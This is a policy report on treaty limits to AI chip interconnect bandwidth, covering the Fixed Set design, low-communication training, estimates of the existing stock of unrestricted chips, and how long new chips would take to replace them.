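# AI chips already in use and treaty limits on chip-to-chip links

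## What a link limit does and why chips already in use escape it

An interconnect cap is a proposed limit on how fast an AI chip may exchange data with other chips, or on how many chips it may connect to. It is meant to keep anyone from joining thousands of chips into a cluster large enough to train the most capable AI models, while leaving each chip useful for smaller work. Some AI treaty proposals include a cap, but no agreement in force does. The best-known designs build the limit into the chip. A treaty that adopted a cap would immediately face a problem, because manufacturers have already sold millions of AI chips without a built-in limit and sell more every quarter.

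### Why large training runs need fast links

An AI accelerator, or "chip" for short, is a processor designed for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's H100 and Google's TPU are examples. Developers use these chips for training and inference. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, by running enormous amounts of text or images through it. Inference means running a finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question.

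One chip cannot hold a large model. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes (GB). An H100 chip has 80 GB of memory, so it takes eleven H100s just to store the model. Training it in a reasonable time takes thousands more. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what a leading developer uses.

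With that many chips, a developer usually sorts them into groups, each of which holds a complete copy of the model and trains on its own share of the text. After every batch of text, each group computes its own gradients, a list of how much each parameter should change. The groups then have to average their lists before they go on, or the copies will diverge. Since the list has an entry for every parameter, it is as large as the model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculated how much data this involves for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained largely in groups of 128 H100s at about 6.2 seconds per batch. Each group must send about 810 GB and receive as much in that time, or 131 GB per second (GB/s) in each direction.

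Inference needs almost none of this bandwidth, because copies of a finished model run independently and only the text of questions and answers crosses the boundary of the group. Scher and Thiergart put that traffic at 85 kilobytes per second (KB/s) for the same 128 chips, about 1.5 million times less than training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured a similar gap in a small hardware test. Four of Nvidia's older A100 chips, split between two servers, sent 2 to 3 GB/s between the servers during training and about 10 KB/s during text inference. Image generation peaked at around 700 KB/s, still far below training. An interconnect cap depends on this difference, because a limit set between the two rates would cripple training across groups without affecting inference.

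### The levels of links

Data leaves a chip by more than one route, at quite different speeds. The fastest route joins chips inside a server or rack. On the H100 this link is called NVLink, and Nvidia lists it at 900 GB/s, counting both directions. Older servers typically joined eight chips this way, while newer systems join a whole rack. Each chip in Nvidia's 72-chip GB300 NVL72 needs 18 ports of 400 gigabits per second, according to The Executive Brief's *Delos Data's Dan Daly tackles rack-scale networking with 36 OSFP ports*. That works out to 900 GB/s each way, twice the H100's rate. AMD's Helios rack, the subject of *204.8T of Switching Capacity Per Tray in the AMD Helios AI Rack* (2026), also joins 72 chips into one fast group.

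A slower connection, called PCIe, links the chip to its host computer, the ordinary processor that manages the server. Nvidia gives its speed on the H100 as 128 GB/s, again counting both directions together. From the host, data can pass to a network adapter and out of the server.

Beyond the rack, cables and switches carry data across the data centre and sometimes between data centres. AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026) describes network speeds that have risen from 400 to 800 gigabits per second (50 to 100 GB/s) and are heading for 1,600 (200 GB/s), doubling roughly every two years. A cap has to cover all of these routes. If it throttled only NVLink, an operator could send the data through the host instead, though more slowly, as O'Gara and colleagues point out.

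### The Fixed Set and the 1 GB/s figure

Most later work refers to the "Fixed Set", a design that Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described in January 2024. Chips in a Fixed Set communicate at full speed only within an approved group, called a pod, and slowly with everything else. Sarbakysh and Moskvin credit Kulp's team with introducing the mechanism, but the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, had published the core idea three months earlier. In a rule of 25 October 2023, BIS asked the public for ways to stop exported chips from training large models and gave the example of a product containing up to, say, 256 accelerators that could not communicate with the outside at more than 1 GB/s in at least one direction.

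The two versions fit together, and with the details that O'Gara and colleagues add, the design works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer assembles a set of chips, together with the host processors and network cards that serve them, and gives each device a private cryptographic key inside tamper-proof circuitry.
2. When two devices connect, each sends the other a signature made with its key. If the signatures show that both belong to the same pod, they exchange data at full speed.
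3. Any other device counts as outside the pod, and traffic across the boundary stays under the limit.
4. The chips test for unauthorised changes, such as an extra chip in the pod or altered firmware (the low-level software that controls the hardware), and stop working if they find one.

Limiting "at least one direction" is enough to disrupt training, which needs gradients to leave the pod and averages to return. Loading a finished model into a pod needs only the inward direction, which can stay fast.

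The proposed limit of 1 GB/s applies to a whole pod, whereas a single H100 can exchange 900 GB/s with its neighbours. Split among 256 chips, the limit leaves each about 4 megabytes per second (MB/s). Sending the gradients of Llama 3.1 405B out of a pod would take thirteen and a half minutes, while Meta's cluster finished a whole batch in 6.2 seconds. If the training method stayed the same, a three-month run would take more than thirty years.

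BIS had export policy in mind rather than a treaty. Chips with such a limit could have avoided the licence requirement for the most powerful accelerators. Earlier American controls had used link speed differently, counting a chip's interconnect bandwidth when deciding whether to restrict it. BIS (2023) dropped that test in the same rule. Selling chips in fixed sets is still discussed as a possible export condition, for example in the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*.

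A fixed pod is hard to maintain because chips in large clusters fail regularly, and a pod that accepts only its original members cannot easily take a replacement. O'Gara and colleagues therefore describe an adjustable cap, in which each chip carries a secure identity and a maximum number of partners that only an authorised body, such as a regulator, can change. This is more flexible, but an attacker who forges the regulator's instruction can raise the cap. Another problem is that a network card or switch can detect only the devices directly attached to it, not the size of the whole cluster. One proposed solution is for chips to encrypt everything they send, so that whoever hands out the decryption keys controls which chips can join. The H100 has circuits for encrypting its PCIe traffic, but its NVLink ports would probably need their own.

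### Training that needs less communication

The thirty-year figure assumes that developers keep averaging gradients after every batch, but they don't have to. In DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, each group trains on its own for perhaps hundreds of steps before comparing results with the others. Compressing the data they send can reduce traffic further. Scher and Thiergart assume a hundredfold reduction from each technique and multiply the two, which they admit is rough. By that estimate, traffic for Llama 3.1 405B falls from 131 GB/s to about 13 MB/s per pod.

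This is bad news for the 1 GB/s figure. Set beside the other rates, it turns out to lie far above what such a run would need:

| Traffic or limit | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| H100 to other chips in its server, both directions together | 900 GB/s | Nvidia |
| Ordinary training, per 128-chip pod, each direction | 131 GB/s | Scher and Thiergart |
| One 800-gigabit network link | 100 GB/s | AMD |
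| **Proposed cap for a whole pod** | **1 GB/s** | BIS |
| Low-communication training, per 128-chip pod, each direction | 13 MB/s | Scher and Thiergart |
| Stricter example cap, each direction | 125 KB/s | Scher and Thiergart |
| Text inference, per 128-chip pod | 85 KB/s | Scher and Thiergart |

The experiment by Sarbakysh and Moskvin supports the same conclusion. They trained a small Llama model across their two servers with DiLoCo, exchanging results every 500 steps, which cut total traffic between the servers from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB. The remaining traffic came in bursts of 0.15 to 0.20 GB/s. A monitor set to 1 MB/s easily detected these bursts, but a 1 GB/s cap would not have slowed them.

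Another way around the limit is to split the model into slices, one per pod, with each pod passing only the intermediate results for each token (a word or piece of a word) to the next. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a deliberately narrow model trained this way under their 125 KB/s cap would process 12.5 tokens per second, far too slow to be practical compared with Llama's 2.6 million. The same calculation at 1 GB/s gives 100,000 tokens per second before any compression, only 26 times slower than Llama.

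So a treaty would probably need a much lower limit than the one in circulation, but a lower limit would make loading models slower. At 125 KB/s in both directions, loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod would take about 75 days, which is why Scher and Thiergart would let operators switch to full speed occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. No limit will stay safe permanently, either. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. The largest of these is about a fortieth the size of Llama 3.1 405B, and the results may not carry over to larger models. But the trend favours evaders, and it weakens a cap on new chips as much as one on old chips.

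### No chip yet contains the mechanism

In April 2026, Ansari graded twenty proposed hardware mechanisms on a four-step readiness scale. Ansari rated link limits inside the chip "speculative", the lowest step, which is for concepts without a clear path to implementation, and rated limits enforced from outside, through the surrounding infrastructure, "near-term". The H100 already has the fast links that a pod would use internally, but it has nothing that enforces a slow boundary around them.

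*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, is more optimistic. It estimates that leading firms could give AI chips adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years, building on components that current chips partly have. The two assessments are compatible because the CNAS estimate is for a general security module that could support many kinds of rule, and a link limit would still need its own design. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), by Ma and Forzani, who work on chip architecture at Princeton, likewise describes enforcement hardware as mostly policy proposals so far, with few designs that an engineer could build. The prototype by Sarbakysh and Moskvin is monitoring software on the operator's own servers, not enforcement hardware, and they call it trivially easy to fool.

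### Legacy chips and the loophole

A link-restricted chip has a built-in mechanism that enforces the cap. A legacy chip is any accelerator made without that mechanism, whatever its age. For now, legacy chips include the H100 and every newer accelerator on sale, among them the most powerful chips in the world.

A cap inside the chip limits only the chips that contain it, so an operator can join legacy chips into a cluster of any size, at whatever speed the cables and switches allow. The operator doesn't need to forge a key or break a seal, because legacy chips have no mechanism to defeat. If the treaty's only rule is that new chips must carry the mechanism, building such a cluster doesn't violate it.

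An operator could also combine legacy chips with link-restricted ones. The restricted pods would stay within their limit and take the jobs that need little traffic, while the legacy chips handled the heavy exchange of gradients. This division suits reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from their scores. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe it as a large amount of inference with a small amount of conventional training. A restricted chip keeps its boundary intact if it treats every unsigned device as outside its pod. But if the manufacturer exempts a customer's older chips so that new chips can run with them at full speed, data can cross the boundary through the older chips. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could carry averaged gradients between supposedly separate clusters, and an exempted legacy chip could do the same without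 being compromised.

The stock of legacy chips also keeps growing after countries sign a treaty and chipmakers finish designing a restricted chip, because factories keep making the old type until they can make the new one in volume.

A treaty can deal with legacy chips in three ways. It can leave owners to replace them with link-restricted chips in the normal course of business. It can require retrofits, either a firmware update, if the hardware allows one to limit the links, or equipment outside the chip that throttles its traffic. Or it can require states to declare the type, identity and location of each legacy chip in a register and then retire the chips. A state could also combine these, for example by keeping declared chips behind throttled network equipment until it retires them.

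## Estimating how many unrestricted chips exist and who holds them

For now, every accelerator that has been sold and still works is a legacy chip. Manufacturers seldom publish how many they sell, so outsiders have to estimate. The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry. It estimates that the chips sold by the end of 2025 had the combined capacity of about 20 million H100s. Other organisations often start from Epoch's data, as the US Federal Reserve (2026) did for its charts of large AI clusters, so agreement between published figures is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

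### From revenue to chip counts

Nvidia, the largest seller, reports its quarterly revenue from AI computing hardware but not how many chips it sold, so Epoch AI estimates the number from the revenue. It splits each quarter's revenue among chip models, using what Nvidia tells investors about the mix, and divides each share by an average price taken from press and analyst reports. In the quarter that ended in January 2025, Nvidia earned about $11 billion from Blackwell, the generation after the H100, which makes about 300,000 chips at roughly $37,000 each. The main weakness of this method is uncertainty about prices, because reported H100 prices range from $20,000 to $40,000 and some include part of the server.

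Shipment figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide one check on Epoch AI's model. He said the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation (called Hopper) and 6 million Blackwells outside China by October 2025. The model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.5 million Blackwells. Huang was counting dies, the individual pieces of silicon, and each Blackwell chip contains two, so his Blackwell figure is equivalent to 3 million chips, which is much closer to the model's. A treaty would have to specify in advance whether to count chips or dies, because otherwise two honest declarations of the same stock could differ by a factor of two.

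There is less evidence for other makers. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, a chip company that reports its total AI revenue. Epoch AI estimates the number of TPUs by subtracting revenue from networking equipment and other customers, then dividing the rest by an estimated price per chip, based on manufacturing cost and Broadcom's likely profit margin. It puts the price of the v7, the newest TPU in the data, at about $12,000. One research firm's estimate of $8,000 would raise the v7 count by half.

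Such estimates can be far off. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated, largely from satellite images of data centres and analysts' reports, that Amazon had 2.5 million of its Trainium2 chips. The next month Amazon revealed that it had 1.4 million. For Huawei's Ascend chips, Epoch AI relies on other analysts, whose figures differ. SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 for 2025 and Bernstein 700,000. The US Commerce Department said 200,000, though it may have meant only chips made entirely in China.

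### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

To add up different chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares their peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that developers now use widely. It divides each chip's speed by the H100's, about 1,979 trillion operations per second, and multiplies the result by the number of chips. A TPU v7 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents and a Blackwell B200 as about 2.5. The older A100 counts as 0.32, and the H20, a slowed-down chip that Nvidia made for China, counts as 0.15.

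These figures only account for rated processing speed. Nvidia's H200 counts the same as an H100 although it has 141 GB of memory instead of 80, so Llama 3.1 405B fits on six H200s instead of eleven H100s. The figures also leave out software quality, and a fast chip with unreliable software may do less useful work than a slower one. For an interconnect cap, the most important omission is link speed, because two stocks of chips with the same number of H100-equivalents could differ greatly in how well they would work as one cluster.

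Epoch AI now publishes a second index, for inference, that accounts for memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year by this index, while 8-bit capacity grew 2.6 times. The older unit is still better for a treaty about training, because Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate there. Arithmetic speed usually limits training more than memory speed does.

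### The stock by maker and generation

In January 2026 Epoch AI released quarterly estimates for the five largest AI chip makers. The totals below are the sums of those estimates, with Amazon's own figure for Trainium2. The Nvidia and Google figures run to about the end of October 2025, AMD's to September and the others to the end of the year.

| Maker and generation | Chips (millions) | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents (millions) |
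|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100, sold since 2022 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.3 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 4.3 | 1 | 4.3 |
| Nvidia chips for China (A800, H800, H20) | 1.7 | 0.2 on average | 0.4 |
| Nvidia Blackwell (B200, B300) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| Google TPU v5e and older | 2.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Google TPU v5p | 0.7 | 0.46 | 0.3 |
| Google TPU v6e | 2.3 | 0.93 | 2.1 |
| Google TPU v7 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1.4 | 0.67 | 0.9 |
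| Amazon, older chips | 0.2 to 1.0 | 0.19 | up to 0.2 |
| AMD Instinct | 0.8 | 1.3 on average | 1.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 1.3 | 0.6 on average | 0.7 |

The two totals are close, at about 19 million chips and 17 million H100-equivalents, but each chip type's share of them can differ widely. Google's TPUs make up 30% of the chips and 18% of the capacity, while Nvidia's Blackwells make up 13% of the chips and 37% of the capacity. The 2.4 million TPU v5e chips have about as much capacity as 185,000 Blackwells. An inspector tagging every device would therefore spend most of the time on slow chips, while a drafter concerned with capacity could cover more than a third of it by addressing Blackwells alone.

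In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a total of over 15 million H100-equivalents. By May, the estimate for the end of 2025 was 20 million, mainly because the January data lacked most of the fourth quarter. Figures from Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* imply sales of about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in that quarter, nearly two thirds of them from Nvidia.

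In January Epoch AI calculated that the capacity sold per quarter had grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Its October 2026 update instead finds roughly sixfold growth in 2023 and about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Google's TPU shipments alone reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second. If growth across the whole industry stayed at 2.5 times a year, the total passed 40 million H100-equivalents around the end of September 2026.

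### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google was the largest owner, with around 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, mostly in its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of those five companies.

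For a treaty that makes each state responsible for the chips on its territory, location matters more than ownership. Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the capacity sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including Chinese-made chips. To reach most of the stock, a government would need the cooperation of the United States and a handful of companies.

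The ownership shares are less certain than the sales totals. Nvidia tells investors that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, but it doesn't say how much each one bought. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among them, then checks the result against each company's capital spending. The estimates can be far off for a single company. Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year. Omdia, a market research firm, later estimated that it bought 224,000, but Meta never confirmed a number.

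Companies often use AI chips that they don't own. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. OpenAI rented virtually all of them from cloud companies. A register that listed only owners would leave out OpenAI, one of the companies most likely to run the training that the treaty is meant to limit.

### The chips that are hard to place

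Subtracting the five cloud companies, the Chinese buyers and xAI, an American AI developer with about 3%, leaves roughly a fifth of the stock, or 4 million H100-equivalents. Most of this is Nvidia hardware. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of who owns it, and Nvidia may not have one either. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, the analyst Jacob Feldgoise explains in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (CSET and Tavenner, 2026), an interview from a research centre at Georgetown University.

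Many of the chips sold are not yet running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025 and that 16 million were in operation, assuming installation takes three months. If it takes six months, only about 12 million were operating. The other 4 to 8 million were in transit, in server factories or waiting for installation, and an inspector who visited only working data centres would miss them.

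Epoch AI counts a chip when its maker sells it, so resale doesn't affect the total but can make the estimates of who owns the chips wrong. It doesn't subtract scrapped chips, though it expects the effect to be small because most of the chips are so new. It also leaves out A100s sold before 2022, the gaming processors that some AI developers use, and the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves.

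There is very little public evidence about state and military holdings. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers more than 500 systems but relies on public data, which would not reveal a classified one. The Federal Reserve treats the Chinese entries in Epoch AI's cluster data as lower bounds for a similar reason. The sales total would still include Nvidia chips in a military cluster, because Nvidia booked the revenue, but they would be counted in the unexplained fifth or under a contractor's name.

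Smuggled chips are better studied. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many got there anyway. It uses two methods. The first takes the roughly 157,000 diverted or missing chips described in indictments and press investigations and scales that number up to account for undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of grey-market sellers in China by the volume each one handles. The blended estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million, which corresponds to about 466,000 physical chips. CSET and Tavenner cite a similar estimate of over 450,000 for 2024 and 2025.

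The range is wide mainly because nobody knows the detection rate, which Epoch AI puts anywhere from 10% to 80%. Its evidence also depends on two cases that account for more than four fifths of the documented chips. One case, which resembles what a treaty inspector might find, involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 when it catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proven whether the other 50,000 went to China. Trade statistics show a similar gap. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

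### How far off the count could be

Most of Epoch AI's intervals for individual chips and quarters span about a factor of two. The Nvidia figures are the most reliable because they rest on reported revenue and roughly match Huang's numbers. Estimates for Huawei in 2025 differ by a factor of four, and the interval for smuggled chips spans more than a factor of five.

A treaty body could count some of the stock much more accurately than this. With access to the shipment records of Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, it would no longer have to guess prices, and it could compare those records with what states declare. The large cloud companies keep their chips in a limited number of very big buildings, which inspectors can visit. Huawei's output would be as easy to count if China opened the company's books, but otherwise estimates would be close to guesswork. Chips that are resold, smuggled or held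 by small owners would remain hard to count under any arrangement, because the maker's records stop at the first buyer.

How precisely a treaty must count chips depends on how many hidden chips could do harm. O'Gara and colleagues' example of a leading developer's cluster has 100,000 H100s, or half a percent of the stock at the end of 2025. Even for Nvidia, Epoch AI's count of Blackwells is about 460,000 chips lower than Huang's, a difference large enough to supply the capacity of eleven such clusters. Estimates from revenue are accurate enough for planning a treaty, but not for verifying that a state has declared all its chips.

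## Working out how long new chips take to replace the old stock

The simplest way to deal with legacy chips is to wait. Once manufacturers sell only link-restricted chips, legacy chips make up a smaller share of the world's computing capacity every year, because total capacity grows and some of the old chips wear out. Rough estimates of how long this takes range from about two years to never, depending mainly on how many new chips the treaty allows.

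### The replacement formula

Suppose total AI computing capacity grows g-fold each year and a fraction r of the legacy capacity survives each year. After t years in which every new chip is link-restricted, the legacy capacity has shrunk to rᵗ of its starting level, while the total has grown to gᵗ times its starting level. Dividing one by the other gives

legacy share = (r/g)ᵗ

If growth is 3.3-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimated in January 2026, and no old chips fail (r = 1), the legacy share falls to 30% after one year, 9% after two and 3% after three. At the more recent estimate of about 2.5-fold a year, it falls to 40%, 16% and 6%.

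Capacity grows as companies spend more and chips improve. Epoch AI reports that the largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, while chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Together, these rates imply growth of about 2.2 times a year, and Epoch AI expects growth of two to three times a year as long as spending keeps rising at this pace.

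The formula measures the legacy share of computing capacity. Legacy chips make up a larger share of devices because they are usually slower. The formula also assumes that every manufacturer switches to restricted chips. If makers of 5% of new capacity stay outside the treaty, the legacy share levels off at 5% instead of falling to zero. At 2.5-fold growth, it would still be 11% after three years. The number of unrestricted chips would also keep growing with the industry.

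### How long chips stay in use

The examples below assume that r is 0.85, which means that 15% of the remaining old capacity disappears each year and half of the original capacity is gone after a little over four years. This rate is only for illustration and is not a measured value.

A chip's lifetime in a company's accounts is a poor guide to r, because the owner can keep running the chip after its book value reaches zero. Failure rates can mislead too, because a technician may be able to repair a failed chip. And if an owner replaces a working chip with a newer one, someone else can buy the old one. For a treaty, a chip has left the stock only when nobody can use it again. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts broken chips as working until the treaty body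 certifies their destruction.

Owners have reasons to replace working chips. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing per unit of electricity grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so a chip made four years later does roughly six and a half times as much work with the same power. A data centre that cannot get more electricity can therefore do much more computing by replacing its chips.

But demand for computing is currently strong enough to keep older chips in use. Epoch AI reports that hourly chip rental prices have risen by about 30% in 2026. The AI developer Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, the older of xAI's two large data centres in Memphis, and part of the newer one. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. An owner who can rent out old chips at such prices is unlikely to scrap them, so r is probably close to 1 for now.

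Most AI chips are also too new to show how long they will last. The stock tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of the capacity at the end of that year was less than a year old. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of ways to build treaty enforcement into AI hardware, warns that AI development after 2030 may still run on chips installed between 2025 and 2030.

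The uncertainty about r hardly matters while the industry is growing fast, but it matters much more once growth stops. At 3.3-fold growth, changing r from 1 to 0.85 lowers the legacy share after two years from 9% to 7%.

### A limit on production slows replacement

If a treaty freezes total capacity, so that manufacturers may only replace what wears out, g is 1 and the legacy share falls only as fast as the old chips disappear. With r at 0.85, the share takes about 14 years to reach 10%. It takes 45 years if only 5% of the old capacity disappears each year, and six and a half years if 30% does.

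A milder treaty might hold yearly sales at their current level. Epoch AI points out that the stock can keep growing for years even if spending stays flat. The third row of the table below assumes that yearly sales stay equal to two thirds of the starting stock, roughly the 2025 level, and that 15% of all chips wear out each year.

| Scenario | Legacy share after 1, 2 and 3 years | Years until 10% |
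|---|---|---|
| Capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, no chips wear out | 30%, 9%, 3% | 1.9 |
| Capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, no chips wear out | 40%, 16%, 6% | 2.5 |
| Yearly sales stay flat, 15% of chips wear out | 56%, 37%, 26% | 7 |
| Total capacity frozen, 15% of legacy chips wear out | 85%, 72%, 61% | 14 |
| No new chips at all | 100%, 100%, 100% | Never |

This result complicates treaty drafting, because the governments most worried about large training runs may also want to limit the world's computing capacity. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds caps on chip production in two of them. It also describes halting production as a last resort if states cannot track where new chips go. Either measure would preserve the legacy share for longer.

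A treaty could reduce the conflict by letting manufacturers sell a restricted chip whenever an owner hands in legacy chips of equal capacity. Total capacity would stay fixed, but the speed of replacement would depend on the exchange rules instead of on wear. A rule that required owners to exchange half of their remaining legacy capacity each year would bring the legacy share to 10% in a little over three years, if factories could make enough restricted chips.

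### The wait for restricted chips

All of these times start from the day factories switch from making ordinary chips to making restricted ones, and the legacy stock keeps growing until then. The stock was about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. After two more years of unrestricted sales, it would be about 218 million if it grew 3.3-fold a year, or 125 million if it grew 2.5-fold a year.

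Delaying the switch doesn't change how quickly the legacy share falls afterwards, since it starts at 100% whenever the switch happens. But the same percentage represents many more chips after a delay. If no chips wear out, a legacy share of 3% three years after the switch means 20 million H100-equivalents if manufacturers had switched at the end of 2025, and 218 million if they switch at the end of 2027.

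The length of the wait depends on chip design. CNAS estimates that development alone would take 18 months to four years. Ansari cites the same CNAS study for the estimate that such mechanisms would take another four years to become widespread enough. The total is five and a half to eight years.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) read the CNAS development estimate as two to five years. The difference seems to come from the assumed attacker. CNAS considered attackers of different strengths, and Scher and colleagues chose the case in which a capable state might try to break the mechanism secretly but would face serious consequences if caught. They saw no significant progress for more than a year after CNAS published its study in January 2024, so they count the two to five years from 2025. Like Ansari, they cite CNAS's estimate that new chips would then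 take about four more years to spread. They think retrofitting old chips could take only one to two years if states already know where the chips are.

In an earlier MIRI study, Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about new chips. They allow two to five years for more secure chips, including the time for these chips to saturate the stock, and one to three years for adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers.

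If "widespread" means that legacy chips have fallen to 10% of capacity, then under the replacement formula, new chips would take four years to become widespread if capacity grew only about 1.8-fold a year. At 2.5-fold growth, they would take two and a half years. The four-year estimate is therefore cautious if the boom continues, but far too short if the treaty freezes production.

Even at the fastest pace, with a leading chipmaker starting development in December 2026 and finishing in 18 months, restricted chips could not ship until mid-2028. By then, if the legacy stock grew 2.5-fold a year, it would be about 200 million H100-equivalents. If development took four years, the same growth rate would give almost 2 billion by the end of 2030, but that rate may not last that long. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026 and sees no guarantee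 of rapid growth after that.

The best-developed general design for hardware enforcement, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee or FlexHEG, puts a separate processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure to check what an AI chip does. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites an estimate that convincing prototypes would take about 18 months of concerted work, though deployment could take several years. It suggests the US government could speed this up with a defence contract that Nvidia would have to put ahead of other orders. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, companies plan to build so many data centres before 2030 that such systems probably need to be in use at scale by 2027 or sooner to reach their full potential, but a prototype begun now would miss that date.

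Governments could shorten the wait by requiring the hardware before they agree on a treaty. CNAS notes that chips can carry the security features for years before anyone uses them. If chips sold in the meantime included a mechanism for limiting links, they would need only an instruction to activate the limit.

### The share of old chips or their absolute number

So far the target has been a legacy share of 10%. Researchers disagree about whether a low share makes a treaty safe, and the answer determines whether a treaty can exempt old chips.

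Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, accepts in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that old chips will run for years without built-in controls. Gomes calls this a genuine limitation, but not a fatal one, because the uncontrolled share will shrink as new chips spread. On this view, rules only need to "govern the margin of new compute entering the ecosystem", and export controls, supply-chain tracking and inspections would deal with smuggling.

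Gomes compares this with the end of leaded petrol and with the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that damage the ozone layer. In both cases governments set stricter standards for new production and tolerated a transition of several years.

The CFC case does support part of the argument. The protocol restricted the production and trade of CFCs but did not make people scrap refrigerators that already contained them. Old equipment kept running, and some of it still leaks CFCs, as does old insulating foam. The ozone layer has begun to recover anyway because the agreement stopped manufacturers from adding to the stock.

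CFCs differ from chips in two ways, however. First, the damage CFCs do depends roughly on the total amount that escapes, so a few thousand forgotten refrigerators make little difference, and nobody can gather the gas from them to cause a sudden disaster. Chips become useful for training a powerful model when someone gathers them together, and a small part of the stock may be enough. Second, a leaking refrigerator eventually runs out of CFCs, whereas a chip can do one training run after another until it fails. Leaded petrol is an even weaker comparison, because drivers burn what is in their tanks within weeks.

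Scher and colleagues take the opposite view to Gomes. In response to the objection that new chips will soon outnumber old ones, they say that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not just their proportion. In *The Closing Window*, also from MIRI, Barnett (2026) likewise says that even if governments can track most of the world's chips, the rest may be enough for a large secret training run.

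The two measures give such different answers because growth lowers the legacy share but removes no old chips. By the replacement formula, the number of old chips left after t years is the starting number times rᵗ, which does not depend on g. If r is 1, the number never falls. At r = 0.85, a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents would take about 33 years to shrink to 100,000.

Part of the disagreement comes from different aims. Gomes wants hardware rules mainly to record large training runs and make evasion more expensive, so covering 90% of capacity would be a success. He compares the rules to door locks, which don't stop every burglar. The MIRI authors want to prevent even one training run that could lead to an AI more capable than humans in every field, so for them the remaining 10% could defeat the treaty.

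Scher and Thiergart's "performance effect" is a better argument for looking at the share than the comparison with CFCs. Under this effect, whoever has the most computing power tends to have the most capable models. If a treaty only concerns the most advanced models at any given time, watching the largest operators may be enough, and a fixed stock of old chips matters less as others build bigger clusters. But this works only if the others keep training bigger models. If the treaty stops them from doing so, they can't outpace a violator, whose old chips could then train the most capable model in the world.

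For a treaty meant to prevent large training runs, the absolute number is therefore the better measure. Inspectors can watch legacy chips whose location they know, so the danger comes from the chips that nobody monitors. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that there are about a million of these today. They also point out that if a treaty controls all new production, inspectors need to find hidden chips only once, when the treaty starts. Controlling production, as Gomes proposes, keeps the problem from growing but doesn't deal with the chips already hidden.

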